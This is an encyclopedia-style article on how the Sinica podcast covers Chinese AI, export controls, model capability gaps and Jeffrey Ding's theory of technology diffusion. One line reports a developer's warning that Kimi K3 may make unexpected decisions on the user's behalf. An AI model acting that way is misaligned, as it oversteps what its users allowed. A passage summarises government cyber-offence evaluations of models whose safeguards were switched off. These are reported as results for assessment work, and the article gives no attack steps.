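# The Sinica Podcast on Chinese AI and the US–China AI race

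## The podcast and its episodes on AI

Sinica is a weekly English-language podcast on current affairs in China. Its host is Kaiser Kuo, an American writer and musician who has spent much of his adult life in Beijing. He started it with Jeremy Goldkorn on 1 April 2010, when both lived in Beijing. It has about a million listeners a year, according to *CEAS Helps Sinica Bring “More Light and Less Heat” to Conversations* (2024), an announcement from the Center for East Asian Studies at the University of Wisconsin–Madison.

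AI is one of many subjects the podcast covers. Of the eight episodes that Kuo listed in *Sinica Podcast* between 11 September and late November 2026, only one was mainly about AI; others dealt with rare earths, African development and a proposed school syllabus. But he has returned to AI repeatedly since 2017, mostly to ask the same few questions: how capable Chinese AI is, whether inventing a technology matters more than spreading it through an economy, and whether the United States and China are in an "AI race" at all.

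### From Baidu to a subscription site

Kuo was born in New York State in 1966 to parents from China. In 1989 he co-founded Tang Dynasty, a heavy metal band that became very successful in China. After leaving the band in 1999, he worked in and around the Chinese technology business as an editor, a reporter and in communications. From 2010 to April 2016 he was director of international communications at Baidu, China's leading search engine. So for its first six years, Sinica was Kuo's spare-time project, while his day job was to explain a Chinese technology company to foreigners. Kuo saw little tension between the two. In the Holmes Report's *Baidu's Kaiser Kuo Steps Down And Returns To US*, he called the podcast a hobby and described both it and his job as ways of helping people understand China better.

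Kuo's years at Baidu are relevant to the AI episodes because Baidu is one of the companies they discuss. It was among the first Chinese firms to answer ChatGPT with a chatbot, releasing Ernie Bot in 2023. Kuo is open about the connection, and mentioned in a 2025 episode that he had worked there with the AI researcher Andrew Ng (Kuo, 2025). He also doesn't seem protective of his old employer. When discussing new Chinese models in *China’s draft regulations on generative AI, with Kendra Schaefer and Jeremy Daum*, he gave Baidu's launch as an example of one that disappointed.

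Kuo left Baidu when an American startup bought the show. In June 2016 he and Goldkorn announced, in an episode note kept on ChinaFile's *Kaiser Kuo* page, that they were joining SupChina, a New York media company later renamed The China Project. The company closed in November 2023. In The China Project's *Some sad news*, Kuo and three colleagues explained that expected funding had fallen through. They also blamed years of accusations in the US and China that the company was working for the other country's government, which had run up legal bills and scared off investors. That is the company's own account, but Wang, Han and Patrick, in *US media outlet The China Project to close over lack of funds*, also reported attacks from American China hawks and a nationalistic Chinese tabloid.

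Kuo brought the show back in 2024 on his own subscription site, with Goldkorn as the guest on the first episode. Money from the University of Wisconsin–Madison covered the gap, and Kuo told the Center for East Asian Studies that he might not have managed without it. He was still thanking the university on air in June 2026. That month he also recorded his last episode from his house in North Carolina before moving back to Beijing. The audio is free, as are full transcripts from 2023, but non-subscribers can read only the opening minutes of most transcripts from 2024 on.

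### The vocabulary and the episodes

Listeners need some vocabulary to follow the conversations. Generative AI is software that produces new text, images or sound after learning patterns from existing material. A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models at a given date, so a model can lose the title within months. An open-weight model has parameters (the numbers set in training) that anyone can download, run and adapt. Compute is the processing power, mostly from specialised chips, that developers use to train and run AI models. Export controls are the US rules that have limited the sale of advanced AI chips and chipmaking tools to China since October 2022. Kuo sometimes starts the story in 2018, when Washington acted against the Chinese firms ZTE and Huawei.

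Other terms come from economics. A general-purpose technology, such as electricity, keeps improving and has uses across most of an economy. Diffusion is the spread of such a technology into everyday use by firms, public bodies and people. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding says a country has a "diffusion deficit" when it is worse at adopting new technologies than its record of inventing them suggests.

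Artificial general intelligence (AGI) would match or exceed people at most intellectual work. The idea of an AI race combines two claims, that the US and China are competing for the same AI goal and that the first to reach it gains a lasting advantage. Someone can believe the first claim without believing the second.

The main episodes on AI are these. WAIC is the World Artificial Intelligence Conference, held each year in Shanghai.

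| Date | Guest | Occasion | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 June 2017 | Kai-Fu Lee | Interview in New York about his turn to AI | How will AI change life and work? |
| 18 October 2018 | Kai-Fu Lee | His book *AI Superpowers* | What do data, policy and venture capital mean for the US–China rivalry in AI? |
| April 2023 | Kendra Schaefer, Jeremy Daum | China's draft rules on generative AI | Will the rules choke off innovation or make room for safe development? |
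| Summer 2023 | Paul Triolo | The revised rules, and his trip to China | Will censorship and chip limits hold Chinese generative AI back? |
| 8 August 2024 | Triolo, Kevin Xu | Triolo's article on the Chinese chip industry | How is China responding to export controls? |
| 27 March 2025 | Jeffrey Ding | His book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* | Is China closing its diffusion deficit? |
| Summer 2025 | Triolo, Ryan Cunningham | WAIC 2025 | What in China's AI strategy is real and what is rhetoric? |
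| 26 December 2025 | Triolo | Donald Trump's approval of Nvidia H200 chip sales to China | What does the approval change, and what becomes of the controls? |
| February 2026 | Kyle Chan | His *Financial Times* article on a "Great Reversal" in technology flows | Where does China stand at the technological frontier? |
| 2 May 2026 | Samm Sacks, Ding, Mieke Eoyang, Selina Xu | Johns Hopkins conference, 3 April | Is "rivalry" the right word? |
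| May 2026 | Alondra Nelson, with Henry Farrell | The same conference | Where do American ideas about AGI come from, and what do they hide? |
| June 2026 | Robert Wright | His book *The God Test* | Is fear of Beijing leading the United States astray? |
| July 2026 | Sacks, Triolo | WAIC 2026 | What do Xi Jinping's AI speech and the Chinese model Kimi K3 signify? |
| 29 September 2026 | Ruby Wang | Her book *China Cure* | How did Chinese healthcare change so fast, and where do AI doctor avatars fit in? |
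| 9 October 2026 | Afra Wang | Her *New Yorker* report on the town of Liangzhu | What lies beneath Chinese optimism about AI? |

The podcast's discussion of AI changed as US–China relations did. In 2017 Lee talked mostly about new technology and work, but an episode sixteen months later had the word "rivalry" in its title. From 2024 on, much of the discussion is about chips and chip policy. The two episodes from autumn 2026 are instead about patients, laid-off programmers and people paying for courses on how to get rich with AI.

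### The guests

Triolo appears regularly, in five of these fifteen episodes, and specializes in the whole supply chain, from chip factories to finished models. He spent about 25 years as a US government analyst at what Kuo, in *The state of China’s generative AI*, called "a certain three-letter agency". He is now a partner at the consultancy DGA Albright Stonebridge Group, where he leads the technology policy practice, and an honorary fellow at the Asia Society Policy Institute.

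Sacks studies Chinese rules on data, cybersecurity and AI. She was until recently at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and the think tank New America. She had moved to a non-resident fellowship at Johns Hopkins by the time of Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026). Daum, a legal scholar at the same Yale centre, runs China Law Translate, a website of translated Chinese laws. Schaefer, his fellow guest in 2023, is a partner at the Beijing-based consultancy Trivium.

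Ding teaches political science at George Washington University and writes ChinAI, a newsletter of his translations of Chinese writing about AI. When he appeared on the podcast in March 2025, Kuo called him perhaps the leading voice in English on Chinese AI (*Is China Gaining Ground in Technology Diffusion?*, 2025). Chan is a fellow at the Brookings Institution and writes High-Capacity, a newsletter on industrial policy and technology. Selina Xu, formerly a China reporter for Bloomberg, leads work on China and AI policy in the private office of Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, joined Xu and Ding on the panel of Sinica's *The China Debate We're Not Having* (2026). In the second conference recording, Farrell, an academic at Johns Hopkins, interviewed Nelson, a sociologist who once directed the White House science office.

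Several guests are investors. Lee ran Google's China business from 2005 to 2009 and then founded Sinovation Ventures, which backs young Chinese companies, according to ChinaFile's *Kai-Fu Lee on Artificial Intelligence in China*. Kevin Xu worked in the Obama White House and at the software platform GitHub before he founded Interconnected Capital, a hedge fund that invests in the AI industry's suppliers. Cunningham's firm, Edgerunner Ventures, funds AI startups.

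Wright, the outsider among the guests, writes about evolution, religion and the human mind, and Kuo introduced his episode as a little outside the show's usual subjects.

### Cognitive empathy

Wright was there partly because Kuo had taken the name of his own method, "cognitive empathy", from him. In *But China!*, Kuo defined cognitive empathy as the discipline of modelling what is going on in another person's mind, as distinct from feeling what that person feels. He had recommended much the same thing for years as "informed empathy" before he heard Wright use the better term, around the time Sinica began. He said cognitive empathy has since become central to how he thinks about China.

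Someone applying cognitive empathy to the chip controls would try to work out what an official in Beijing believes the controls are for, and what that official is likely to do as a result. This doesn't require sympathy for the official or a softer policy. An accurate picture of a rival could just as well support a harder policy, and it is useful to anyone who wants to deceive the rival, a point that Kuo and Wright had on their agenda. If cognitive empathy is a method and not simply a preference for the Chinese side of the story, it also has to be applied to the official in Washington who wrote the controls.

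### Who gets invited

In a 2018 interview with Luchsinger, *«It Is Not Always Just About High-Level Politics»*, Kuo said his ideal guests are people who have published something recently, people whose policy views have consequences, and people with a direct connection to China who can speak the language. These criteria are sensible, but they favour people whose careers rest on contact with China over, say, a defence planner who thinks about Chinese AI but has never lived there.

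In the show's "Paying It Forward" segment, guests recommend other people's work, and this also works as a referral system for new guests. Ding was invited a few weeks after Jessica Chen Weiss, the Johns Hopkins scholar who organised the conference, named him in the segment, and Chan holds the record for mentions, according to Kuo in *Sinica Podcast*. On air, Kuo calls Triolo and Sacks good friends and Weiss a "friend of the pod". Recruiting guests this way resembles snowball sampling, so they probably agree with each other more than people in the field generally do.

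Many of the guests agree with each other and with the host about American policy. Kuo does not claim to be neutral. In his opening to *China's Response to U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls*, Kuo (2024) presented the chip rules as coming from American anxiety about China's rise and a determination to stay on top. He has billed none of the guests since 2022 as a defender of those rules. Views varied more at the conference, where the answers to the question about "rivalry" included a yes, because both sides believe in it. But it was Weiss's conference, and she opened it by questioning whether competition with China has to be zero-sum.

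Nine of the fifteen episodes have at least one guest who invests or sells advice, which raises a separate concern about financial interests. They are Lee's two, Triolo's five, Schaefer's and Ruby Wang's (she runs a health consultancy). A consultant whose clients do business in China may well gain from looser controls, and an investor in AI suppliers can gain or lose from any change in the rules. This is a reason to check these guests' claims but not to dismiss them, because they often know things through their commercial work. Triolo described his 2023 trip to China as "largely client-focused". On that trip he asked people at Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu about the draft AI rules, and could then report that the companies had pressed for changes and were fairly happy with what they got, which few academics could have found out so quickly.

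The episode of 26 December 2025 is the best evidence that Kuo knows about the imbalance. Trump had just agreed to let Nvidia, the American chip designer, sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese buyers, with a 25% cut for the US Treasury. At the start of *Paul Triolo on Nvidia H200s, Chinese EUV Breakthroughs*, Kuo (2025) told listeners that neither he nor Triolo had ever hidden his dislike of earlier attempts to limit technology exports to China. The show notes list a segment on "the good-faith case" that supporters of the controls make against the sale. The segment runs for about seven minutes of the 85-minute episode.

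Seven minutes is more than many partisan programmes would give, and the podcast for once applies cognitive empathy to Washington. Still, two opponents of a policy were making the case for it, and nobody was there to say if they had left out the strongest part or to challenge their own case. How much that matters to the listener depends on how open people are to changing their minds, and Kuo was pessimistic: he had not seen one person change sides after Trump's announcement. If he is right, the choice of guest largely determines the verdict. The notes end with a question that partly avoids this problem: what would have to be true in two or three years for the critics of the sale to have been right? The earliest date for checking is December 2027.

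## How capable Chinese AI is

A country's AI can be capable in at least four ways. Its best model can score well on tests. That model can arrive soon after the best American one, a lag usually measured in months. Its companies can have enough compute to train models and serve them to many millions of users. And its factories can make the advanced chips that supply the compute.

China is much stronger in AI models than in compute or chips. In 2026 its best models came within a few percentage points of the best American ones on many tests and trailed them by roughly half a year. But Chinese companies were short of compute, and the chips they most wanted were American. China can still produce excellent models without making or importing these chips because its labs can rent compute abroad. A lab in Beijing, for example, can train a model on Nvidia chips in a foreign data centre.

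A small gap in test scores can also reflect a long lag. If the best American model answers 96% of a test's questions correctly and the best Chinese model answers 90%, American developers may have needed many months to get from 90% to 96%.

### Forecasts from 2018 and 2023

In October 2018 Lee thought China had arguably already caught up with the United States in AI and might lead over the next five years. He said in The China Project's *Kai-Fu Lee on potential ‘Sputnik moments’ in AI* that AI had entered "the age of implementation" and that China excelled at implementation. He also thought, going by the history of the field, that the next breakthrough could be decades away.

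ChatGPT came out four years later. American companies have built every frontier model since 2023, according to the capabilities index of the research group Epoch AI, so Lee's forecast was wrong about the best models. Lee had expected China to win at implementation, so the forecast is still wrong if ChatGPT is considered an implementation of the transformer, the 2017 design behind it. He also expected the US to be perhaps the unchallenged leader in developed countries. That looks more doubtful now that some 80% of the companies backed by the American investor Andreessen Horowitz reportedly run on Chinese open models, a figure from the notes to Sinica's July 2026 episode.

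In April 2023, Daum said in The China Project's *China's draft regulations on generative AI* that people had assumed Chinese AI was ahead until ChatGPT wowed them. Schaefer found it almost impossible, as an outsider, to tell fact from hype. After state media announced that Fudan University had built China's own ChatGPT, the researchers asked everyone to calm down, saying that they were a tiny team and the model was an experiment.

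Triolo gave Kuo a less dramatic account that August, after his trip to China. He said engineers there already knew about large language models but were surprised that a company would release one to the public as an experiment. He doubted that could happen in China in the same way. Both accounts may be right, since Triolo was talking mainly to people who built such models.

He expected Chinese companies to concentrate on models for particular industries. Huawei had models for coal mining, weather forecasting, railways and drug discovery, and liked to say that they didn't write poems. Baidu was selling models for energy and transport. The companies wanted revenue and also to avoid trouble with the censors, since a general-purpose chatbot would eventually answer a question about politics.

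The final rules on generative AI gave them another reason. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, had proposed in April that providers guarantee the truth of their training data and their models' output, which was practically impossible. It dropped that demand after companies objected, and also dropped a deadline of two or three months for retraining a model that had produced forbidden content. Most importantly, the final version covered only services open to the public, so a model for a mining company was exempt. People in the industry called this light-touch regulation, though Triolo stressed that the rules were interim. He thought general chatbots would spread once companies knew where the regulator stood.

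Triolo described several ways Chinese companies were working around American chip export controls. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, had placed a huge order for the A800 and H800, modified chips that Nvidia released for China after the October 2022 rules. Other buyers were probably getting small numbers of banned chips through front companies. Huawei was training models on its own Ascend chips. Taiwan's TSMC had originally made these, and Triolo expected China's SMIC to take over. He thought domestic chips were less efficient but could still do "a pretty good job". Alibaba and Baidu were also offering customers Llama, an open-weight model from America's Meta. Customers could adapt it with their own data, and Meta had already paid for the compute to train it.

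Triolo was right that Chinese developers would find ways around the controls, but he was more hopeful about domestic chips than the record justifies. KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026) summarises reporting by The Information that Nvidia chips outside China were crucial to Moonshot's Kimi K3, the most prominent Chinese model of 2026. The focus on industry models also did not last. The Chinese models that compete with American ones in 2026 are general models from Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek, none of which was among the companies Kuo asked Triolo to go through.

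Two months before Triolo's episode, Ding warned in *What We Get Wrong About AI & China* that Westerners consistently overestimate Chinese AI. His example was Wu Dao 2.0, a Chinese model that caused great excitement but was soon no longer discussed. It had no paper, and outsiders had no way to use it. Ding found that Chinese labs took one and a half to two years to match OpenAI's GPT-3. He also reviewed 26 language models and found nothing like InstructGPT, OpenAI's method of improving a model with human feedback. He explained that labs at companies like Alibaba had revenue targets to meet, so they put money into an approach only after someone else had shown that it worked.

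Ding correctly predicted that the regulator would soften its draft rules. His estimate of the lag was reasonable for 2023, but the lag has more than halved since. The most outdated remark in the interview is that open-source techniques weren't available to Chinese companies at the time. The warning about hype has held up better, as DeepSeek's test results below show.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026, during the week of the Shanghai conference, and promised to publish the weights by 27 July. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, which made it the largest open model to date, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* (2026). It is a "mixture of experts", a network of 896 specialised parts of which only 16 are active at a time, so it takes far less compute to run than its size suggests. It can take in up to a million tokens (words or pieces of words) at once. Moonshot says changes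 to the design and training make K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as its predecessor at turning compute into capability.

These are some of the scores Moonshot published. Higher is better. All are percentages or points out of 100 except the last row, which is a rating like those used in chess.

| Test | Type of task | Kimi K3 | Claude Fable 5 | GPT 5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSWE | Software engineering | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
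| SWE Marathon | Long software projects | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts online | 91.2 | 88.0 | 90.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Graduate-level science | 93.5 | 92.6 | 94.1 |
| HLE-Full, without tools | Expert questions in many subjects | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |

Moonshot concluded that K3 trails the two American models overall and admitted that it is noticeably worse to use. It warned that K3 may make unexpected decisions on the user's behalf. The scores aren't perfectly comparable, because the models often ran in different software, and K3 usually ran in Moonshot's own. In one of the coding tests, the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 answered when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused a request. The American models in the table are from July and are no longer the newest.

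Kuo read the results much as Moonshot did. He called the release "genuinely notable" but did not join others online in claiming that the gap had closed. The show notes describe K3 as the fourth "arguably frontier-class" Chinese release in a month. This is perhaps more telling than any one score because the progress no longer depends on a single company.

The first independent tests were much less favorable to K3. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports how it did on hacking tasks run by British and American government institutes. One test used 41 real flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. The best American models could exploit an average of 20 of them to run any code they chose, the most serious kind of attack, while K3 did so with none. In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average,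 compared with 28.5 for the best American models and 11 for GLM-5.2, Z.ai's model from the previous month. K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

Hacking is only one skill, and the institutes called their results preliminary. They had also turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capability. Still, a model that matches the leaders in its developer's table of popular tests can be far behind on hard tasks the developer didn't include.

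### The gap in late 2026

Estimates of the gap differ partly because they use different units. In April 2026, Caixin Global (2026) reported a 2.7% performance gap between the top American and Chinese models, citing Stanford University's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6% in June, down from 9% in May and an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, the Chinese state media outlet China Daily reported a gap of around 3% in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026). These figures don't form a trend, since April's is lower than June's. They also change a lot when a single strong model comes out, and shrink automatically as models approach full marks on a test.

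Estimates in months avoid the problem of full marks. The most thorough comes from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, CAISI (2026), which tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April and found it about eight months behind the frontier. CAISI treated models as students and test questions as exam questions. Each model *i* has an ability θᵢ and each question *j* a difficulty δⱼ, and the probability of a correct answer is

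σ(θᵢ − δⱼ),

where σ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1 and equals one half when ability and difficulty match. CAISI found the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results of 35 models on 16 tests. It then drew one trend line through the leading American models and another through the Chinese ones, and measured how many months apart the lines were.

V4 had a rating of 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had 1260. On this scale, GPT-5.5 has more than twelve times V4's odds of solving a given task. The two models' scores on GPQA-Diamond were closer, at 96% and 90%.

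DeepSeek's own results made V4 look only about two months behind. V4 did worse on tests that DeepSeek hadn't reported, including two that aren't public. On one of these, which involves rewriting programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. DeepSeek may have picked tests that favored V4, or V4 may have seen similar questions in training. CAISI's estimate of eight months is more credible, although CAISI also has an interest in the result because it belongs to the Commerce Department, which runs the chip controls. It chose its tests before it saw the results, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA-Diamond to check that it was running the model properly.

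Epoch AI got a similar result from its own index, which also combines many tests. Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months. That calculation, like CAISI's, predates Kimi K3.

In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains that even if scores were perfectly accurate, the lag in months would depend on how one defines it. Suppose a Chinese model scores 100 in July, and American models scored 95 the previous December and 105 in February. The lag is seven months counting from the weaker American model and five counting from the stronger. A smooth line through the American scores gives about six, and scaling01 prefers this method, which CAISI also uses.

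Some newer estimates are lower. A Mozilla report put Chinese open-weight models four months behind, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. Epoch AI also found an average gap of four months since January 2026, but between the best open-weight and closed models from any country. Many of the best open models are Chinese. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) warned in late November of a gap of up to nine months. This is a forecast of what new American restrictions may do, and nobody has measured such a widening yet.

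So a fair estimate for autumn 2026 is a lag of about six months, give or take a couple of months. This estimate covers only publicly available models, not unreleased ones in either country's laboratories.

### Distillation

Chinese developers have got some of this capability from American models through distillation. They have a strong "teacher" model answer questions or demonstrate tasks, then train a "student" model on the results. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents on the practice, and AsiaOne published the findings in *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). In one 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, had another OpenAI model translate them, and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train an Alibaba model. Distillation appeals to labs short of compute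 because they can reuse answers that take a lot of compute to generate.

Distillation is legal and common outside China too, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors. Chinese officials defended distillation as a standard technique at a meeting in Chengdu in July 2026. That September, American authorities publicly accused Chinese companies of distilling on an industrial scale. The notes to Sinica's July episode mention "two-way traffic", which suggests that the accusations go in both directions.

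This makes the gap harder to interpret. A lab that learns from an American model has to wait until that model is out, so part of the lag is the time it takes to copy. If American companies cut off access, the lag could grow even if Chinese engineers were as good as before. A copied model may also be weakest at tasks where the original gives few examples. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's poor hacking scores. That would make sense, because the public versions of the American models have safeguards against hacking, which leave less to copy.

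People disagree about how much of China's progress comes from distillation. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one of several factors, including engineering, algorithms and data. Kimi K3 is some evidence for the second view. A model's answers don't reveal how to spread work evenly over 896 experts, so Moonshot's engineers had to solve such problems themselves.

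But distillation clearly matters to the companies. Z.ai had planned to release its next big model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot has reportedly started to distil models from Google and Meta since OpenAI and Anthropic shut it out (Constantin, *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation*, 2026).

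### Do export controls work?

The controls target compute, and critics have two main complaints about them. Triolo made one in 2023, when he argued that the link between the chips and any military threat is too weak. The purpose of controls on nuclear materials is obvious, he said, but a chip is several steps away from a weapon, and most uses of generative AI are civilian. A supporter could reply that this is the difficulty with a general-purpose technology, since the same chips can train a model for coal mines and a model that breaks into company networks. By July 2026, Kimi K3 could occasionally break into a company network in a simulation.

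The other complaint is that the controls speed up Chinese substitutes. A company that can buy Nvidia chips has little reason to switch to Huawei's and adapt all its software. Ding cited a 2021 survey in which only about 3% of computer vision researchers and students said they would use Chinese software frameworks such as Huawei's or Baidu's. If Washington takes the Nvidia chips away, the same company has to buy from Huawei, and its money and experience help Huawei improve. The technology writer Parekh (2026) wrote in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse* that by the end of November 2026 Huawei was increasingly at the centre of what was left to Chinese AI.

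In August 2024 Kuo complained that the controls kept expanding. The Biden administration had promised a "small yard, high fence", meaning strict limits on a few technologies, but there was talk of adding advanced memory chips. Critics can see the expansion as proof that each round failed, though supporters can equally say that the early rounds left too many loopholes.

In December 2025, Trump decided to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China. Triolo told Kuo that this would let some Chinese developers keep training and running models on American technology. He rejected the claim that it would give China a strategic advantage, since the H200 is not one of Nvidia's more advanced Blackwell chips. But he said the H200 was better than what most companies in China could get.

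The best case for the controls starts from that concession. If the H200 is better than the alternatives, every one sold adds to China's compute. Sales wouldn't necessarily slow Huawei down either, because Beijing wants self-sufficiency anyway. Kuo himself wondered whether it would let companies import many H200s. New chip factories take years to build, while the lead in models can change within months, so even if the controls eventually help Huawei, they could restrict Chinese AI during the years that supporters care about most. Chinese labs rented Nvidia chips abroad, which suggests that domestic ones weren't good enough or that there weren't enough of them.

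Narrower gaps since 2022 don't show whether chip controls have slowed Chinese AI, because nobody knows how close Chinese labs would have come without them. The labs could also fall back on stockpiles, rented chips and distillation. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is a better test. KIberblick reports that anyone supplying advanced American chips to a data centre outside the US now needs a licence if the centre offers Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The Information headlined a report *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips*. The rule could delay GLM-5.5 into 2027, and Moonshot expects that losing all overseas compute would double the time between its major models, from six months to a year or more.

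The predictions of delay come from unnamed insiders and may be too pessimistic. Chinese labs have had years of practice at getting good results from limited resources. V4 cost less to run than the most comparable American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests. On 23 November Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which has 750 billion parameters and, the company says, performs like models three or four times its size.

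Much of the argument over the controls is about timing, because they can reduce China's compute now but strengthen Huawei later. Whether that tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how much the next few years of AI matter. Someone who expects a decisive breakthrough soon will accept it, while someone like Wright, who thinks fear drives chip policy, probably won't. The effect on Chinese models should be visible before long. At its usual pace, Moonshot would release Kimi K4 around January 2027, but without overseas compute the model may not appear until the middle of that year.

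## Invention and diffusion: Jeffrey Ding's argument

In his 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, Jeffrey Ding argues from history that new technologies shift the balance of power towards the countries that use them most widely, whoever invented them. If he is right, the country with the best AI models won't necessarily gain the most from AI, and a lag of about six months might not matter a great deal. Ding, who grew up in Iowa City, told Kuo that technological leadership is less about having brilliant Silicon Valleys than about connecting them to a country's Iowa Cities.

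### The theory

His argument has four main steps:

1. In the long run, a country's geopolitical and military influence depends on sustained economic growth.
2. General-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, do the most for growth because they raise productivity in most industries.
3. No country can keep the breakthroughs in such a broad field to itself, so rivals differ mainly in how widely they adopt them.
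4. Wide adoption depends on large numbers of competent engineers, and therefore on the institutions that train them.

The second step takes a long time, as it did with electricity. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), Ding described how factory owners first used an electric dynamo just to replace the central steam engine, which drove all their machines through shafts and belts. This did little for productivity. The gains came when they powered each machine separately and rearranged the factory to suit. In the United States this happened four decades after the first dynamo, and Ding expects AI to take decades too.

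For the third step, Ding cites an estimate that over 90% of productivity improvements in high-income countries come from knowledge from abroad. If that is even roughly right, a country good at adopting foreign inventions can do very well without many of its own.

Ding's main opponents hold what political scientists call the leading-sector theory, that a country rises by dominating innovation in a few new, fast-growing industries. On this view, China's success with electric cars is a sign that it is overtaking the US. Ding is impressed by the cars but points out that they have only one use, transport. He asks which technology transforms the other. AI will change how electric cars are made and driven, but better electric cars will do little for AI.

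The theories also lead to different policies. A government that believes in leading sectors will fund elite research and try to stop its secrets from leaking. In *The Innovation Fallacy*, Ding (2024) recommended more money for community colleges, for centres that test and adapt new technology for industry, and for specialists who help small manufacturers use it. He thinks research spending has become the standard recommendation for every strategic technology, though he doesn't oppose it.

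The emphasis on education comes from the fourth step. Ding writes that "ordinary engineers, not heroic inventors" matter most for adoption. An engineering discipline turns the know-how of a few experts into standard methods that many people can learn. Ding told UBS that an ordinary AI engineer is someone who can take an open-source model, fine-tune it on an industry's data and show how it would fit into a company's work. He cares much more about how many such engineers a country has than about how good the best ones are.

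One difficulty is that people may recognise a general-purpose technology only in hindsight. About 20 years ago, many expected nanotechnology to be the next one. The political scientist Daniel Drezner raised this problem in *Jeffrey Ding’s Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a review of Ding's book. Ding replied that patents offer early clues. For example, inventors in a much wider range of fields cite machine-learning patents than biotechnology patents. The problem isn't very serious for AI, because the people Ding disagrees with also expect AI to affect most of the economy.

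### Britain, America and Japan

Ding tests the theory on three industrial revolutions. In the first, from about 1780 to 1840, Britain became the world's most productive economy. Ding, drawing on recent work by economic historians, attributes this to the spread of iron machinery through many kinds of business. Mechanics' institutes, which held evening lectures, taught applied mechanics to a much broader group of people than an elite university could. The usual explanation is that Britain had brilliant inventors and dominated cotton textiles, but France also produced many of the major breakthroughs, and Britain's rivals had better higher education for scientists and engineers. Ding told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his account doesn't fully explain why Britain became a great power, and that he only wants to explain how technology contributed, if it did.

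In the second industrial revolution, from about 1870 to 1914, the United States overtook Britain. American companies used machine tools, which made interchangeable parts possible, in almost every branch of manufacturing, though they did not make the most sophisticated machinery. Germany was ahead in chemistry, and America sent its best chemistry students there for their doctorates. By 1907 American factories had more than twice as much horsepower per worker as British or German ones. Ding credits land-grant colleges and technical institutes, which trained many mechanical engineers, and dull but useful work such as standardising screw threads.

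The third case is Japan, which did not overtake the United States. In the 1980s Japanese companies led in consumer electronics and parts of the semiconductor industry, so leading-sector theory would have predicted that Japan would pull ahead. But computers spread more widely through the American economy, especially in services. American universities could set their own software engineering courses, while Japan's education ministry tried to control the curriculum. The US could also hire programmers from abroad. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the reviewers, found this case especially useful because the two theories predict different outcomes.

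David Kang, another reviewer, thinks population is a simpler explanation. Japan had far fewer people than the US, so its total output was never likely to catch up. China has four times as many people as the US, so it needs only a quarter of US output per person to match total US output. Ding replied that Japan came closer than Kang suggests, with GDP reaching 71% of America's in the early 1990s and GDP per person about 85%. China's total GDP is now around 65% of America's, and it is much further behind on efficiency.

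Ding's numbers show that Japan was a serious challenger, but they don't really address Kang's point about China. China could have the larger economy while its average worker still produced far less than an American. Whether that would make it the stronger power depends on how one measures power. Ding favours a measure that combines total GDP with GDP per person, arguing that a populous country has to spend more of its income on welfare and domestic security. That is reasonable, but someone worried about how many warships or data centres China can build might care more about total GDP.

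### China's diffusion deficit

Ding likens China's position today to that of the Soviet Union between 1950 and 1970. The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, led the world in research spending as a share of its economy, and produced about twice as many science PhDs as the US. In one comparison of nine areas of technology, it ranked best at pioneering innovations and worst at adopting them. By the 1970s its productivity growth was slowing, and the Western observers who had been impressed turned out to have overestimated the country.

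Ding (2024) reassessed China along the same lines in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power*, and summarized the main evidence in the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). China looks strong on the usual measures of invention, such as patents, scientific papers and research spending, but its businesses have been slow to adopt industrial software, smart sensors and digital factories. China ranked 83rd in the world, 67 places below the US, on a United Nations agency's index of access to information and communications technology.

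For AI, Ding counted the universities able to train an average AI engineer. A university qualified if it employed at least one researcher who had published at a leading AI conference. In 2020–2021, China had 29 and the US had 159.

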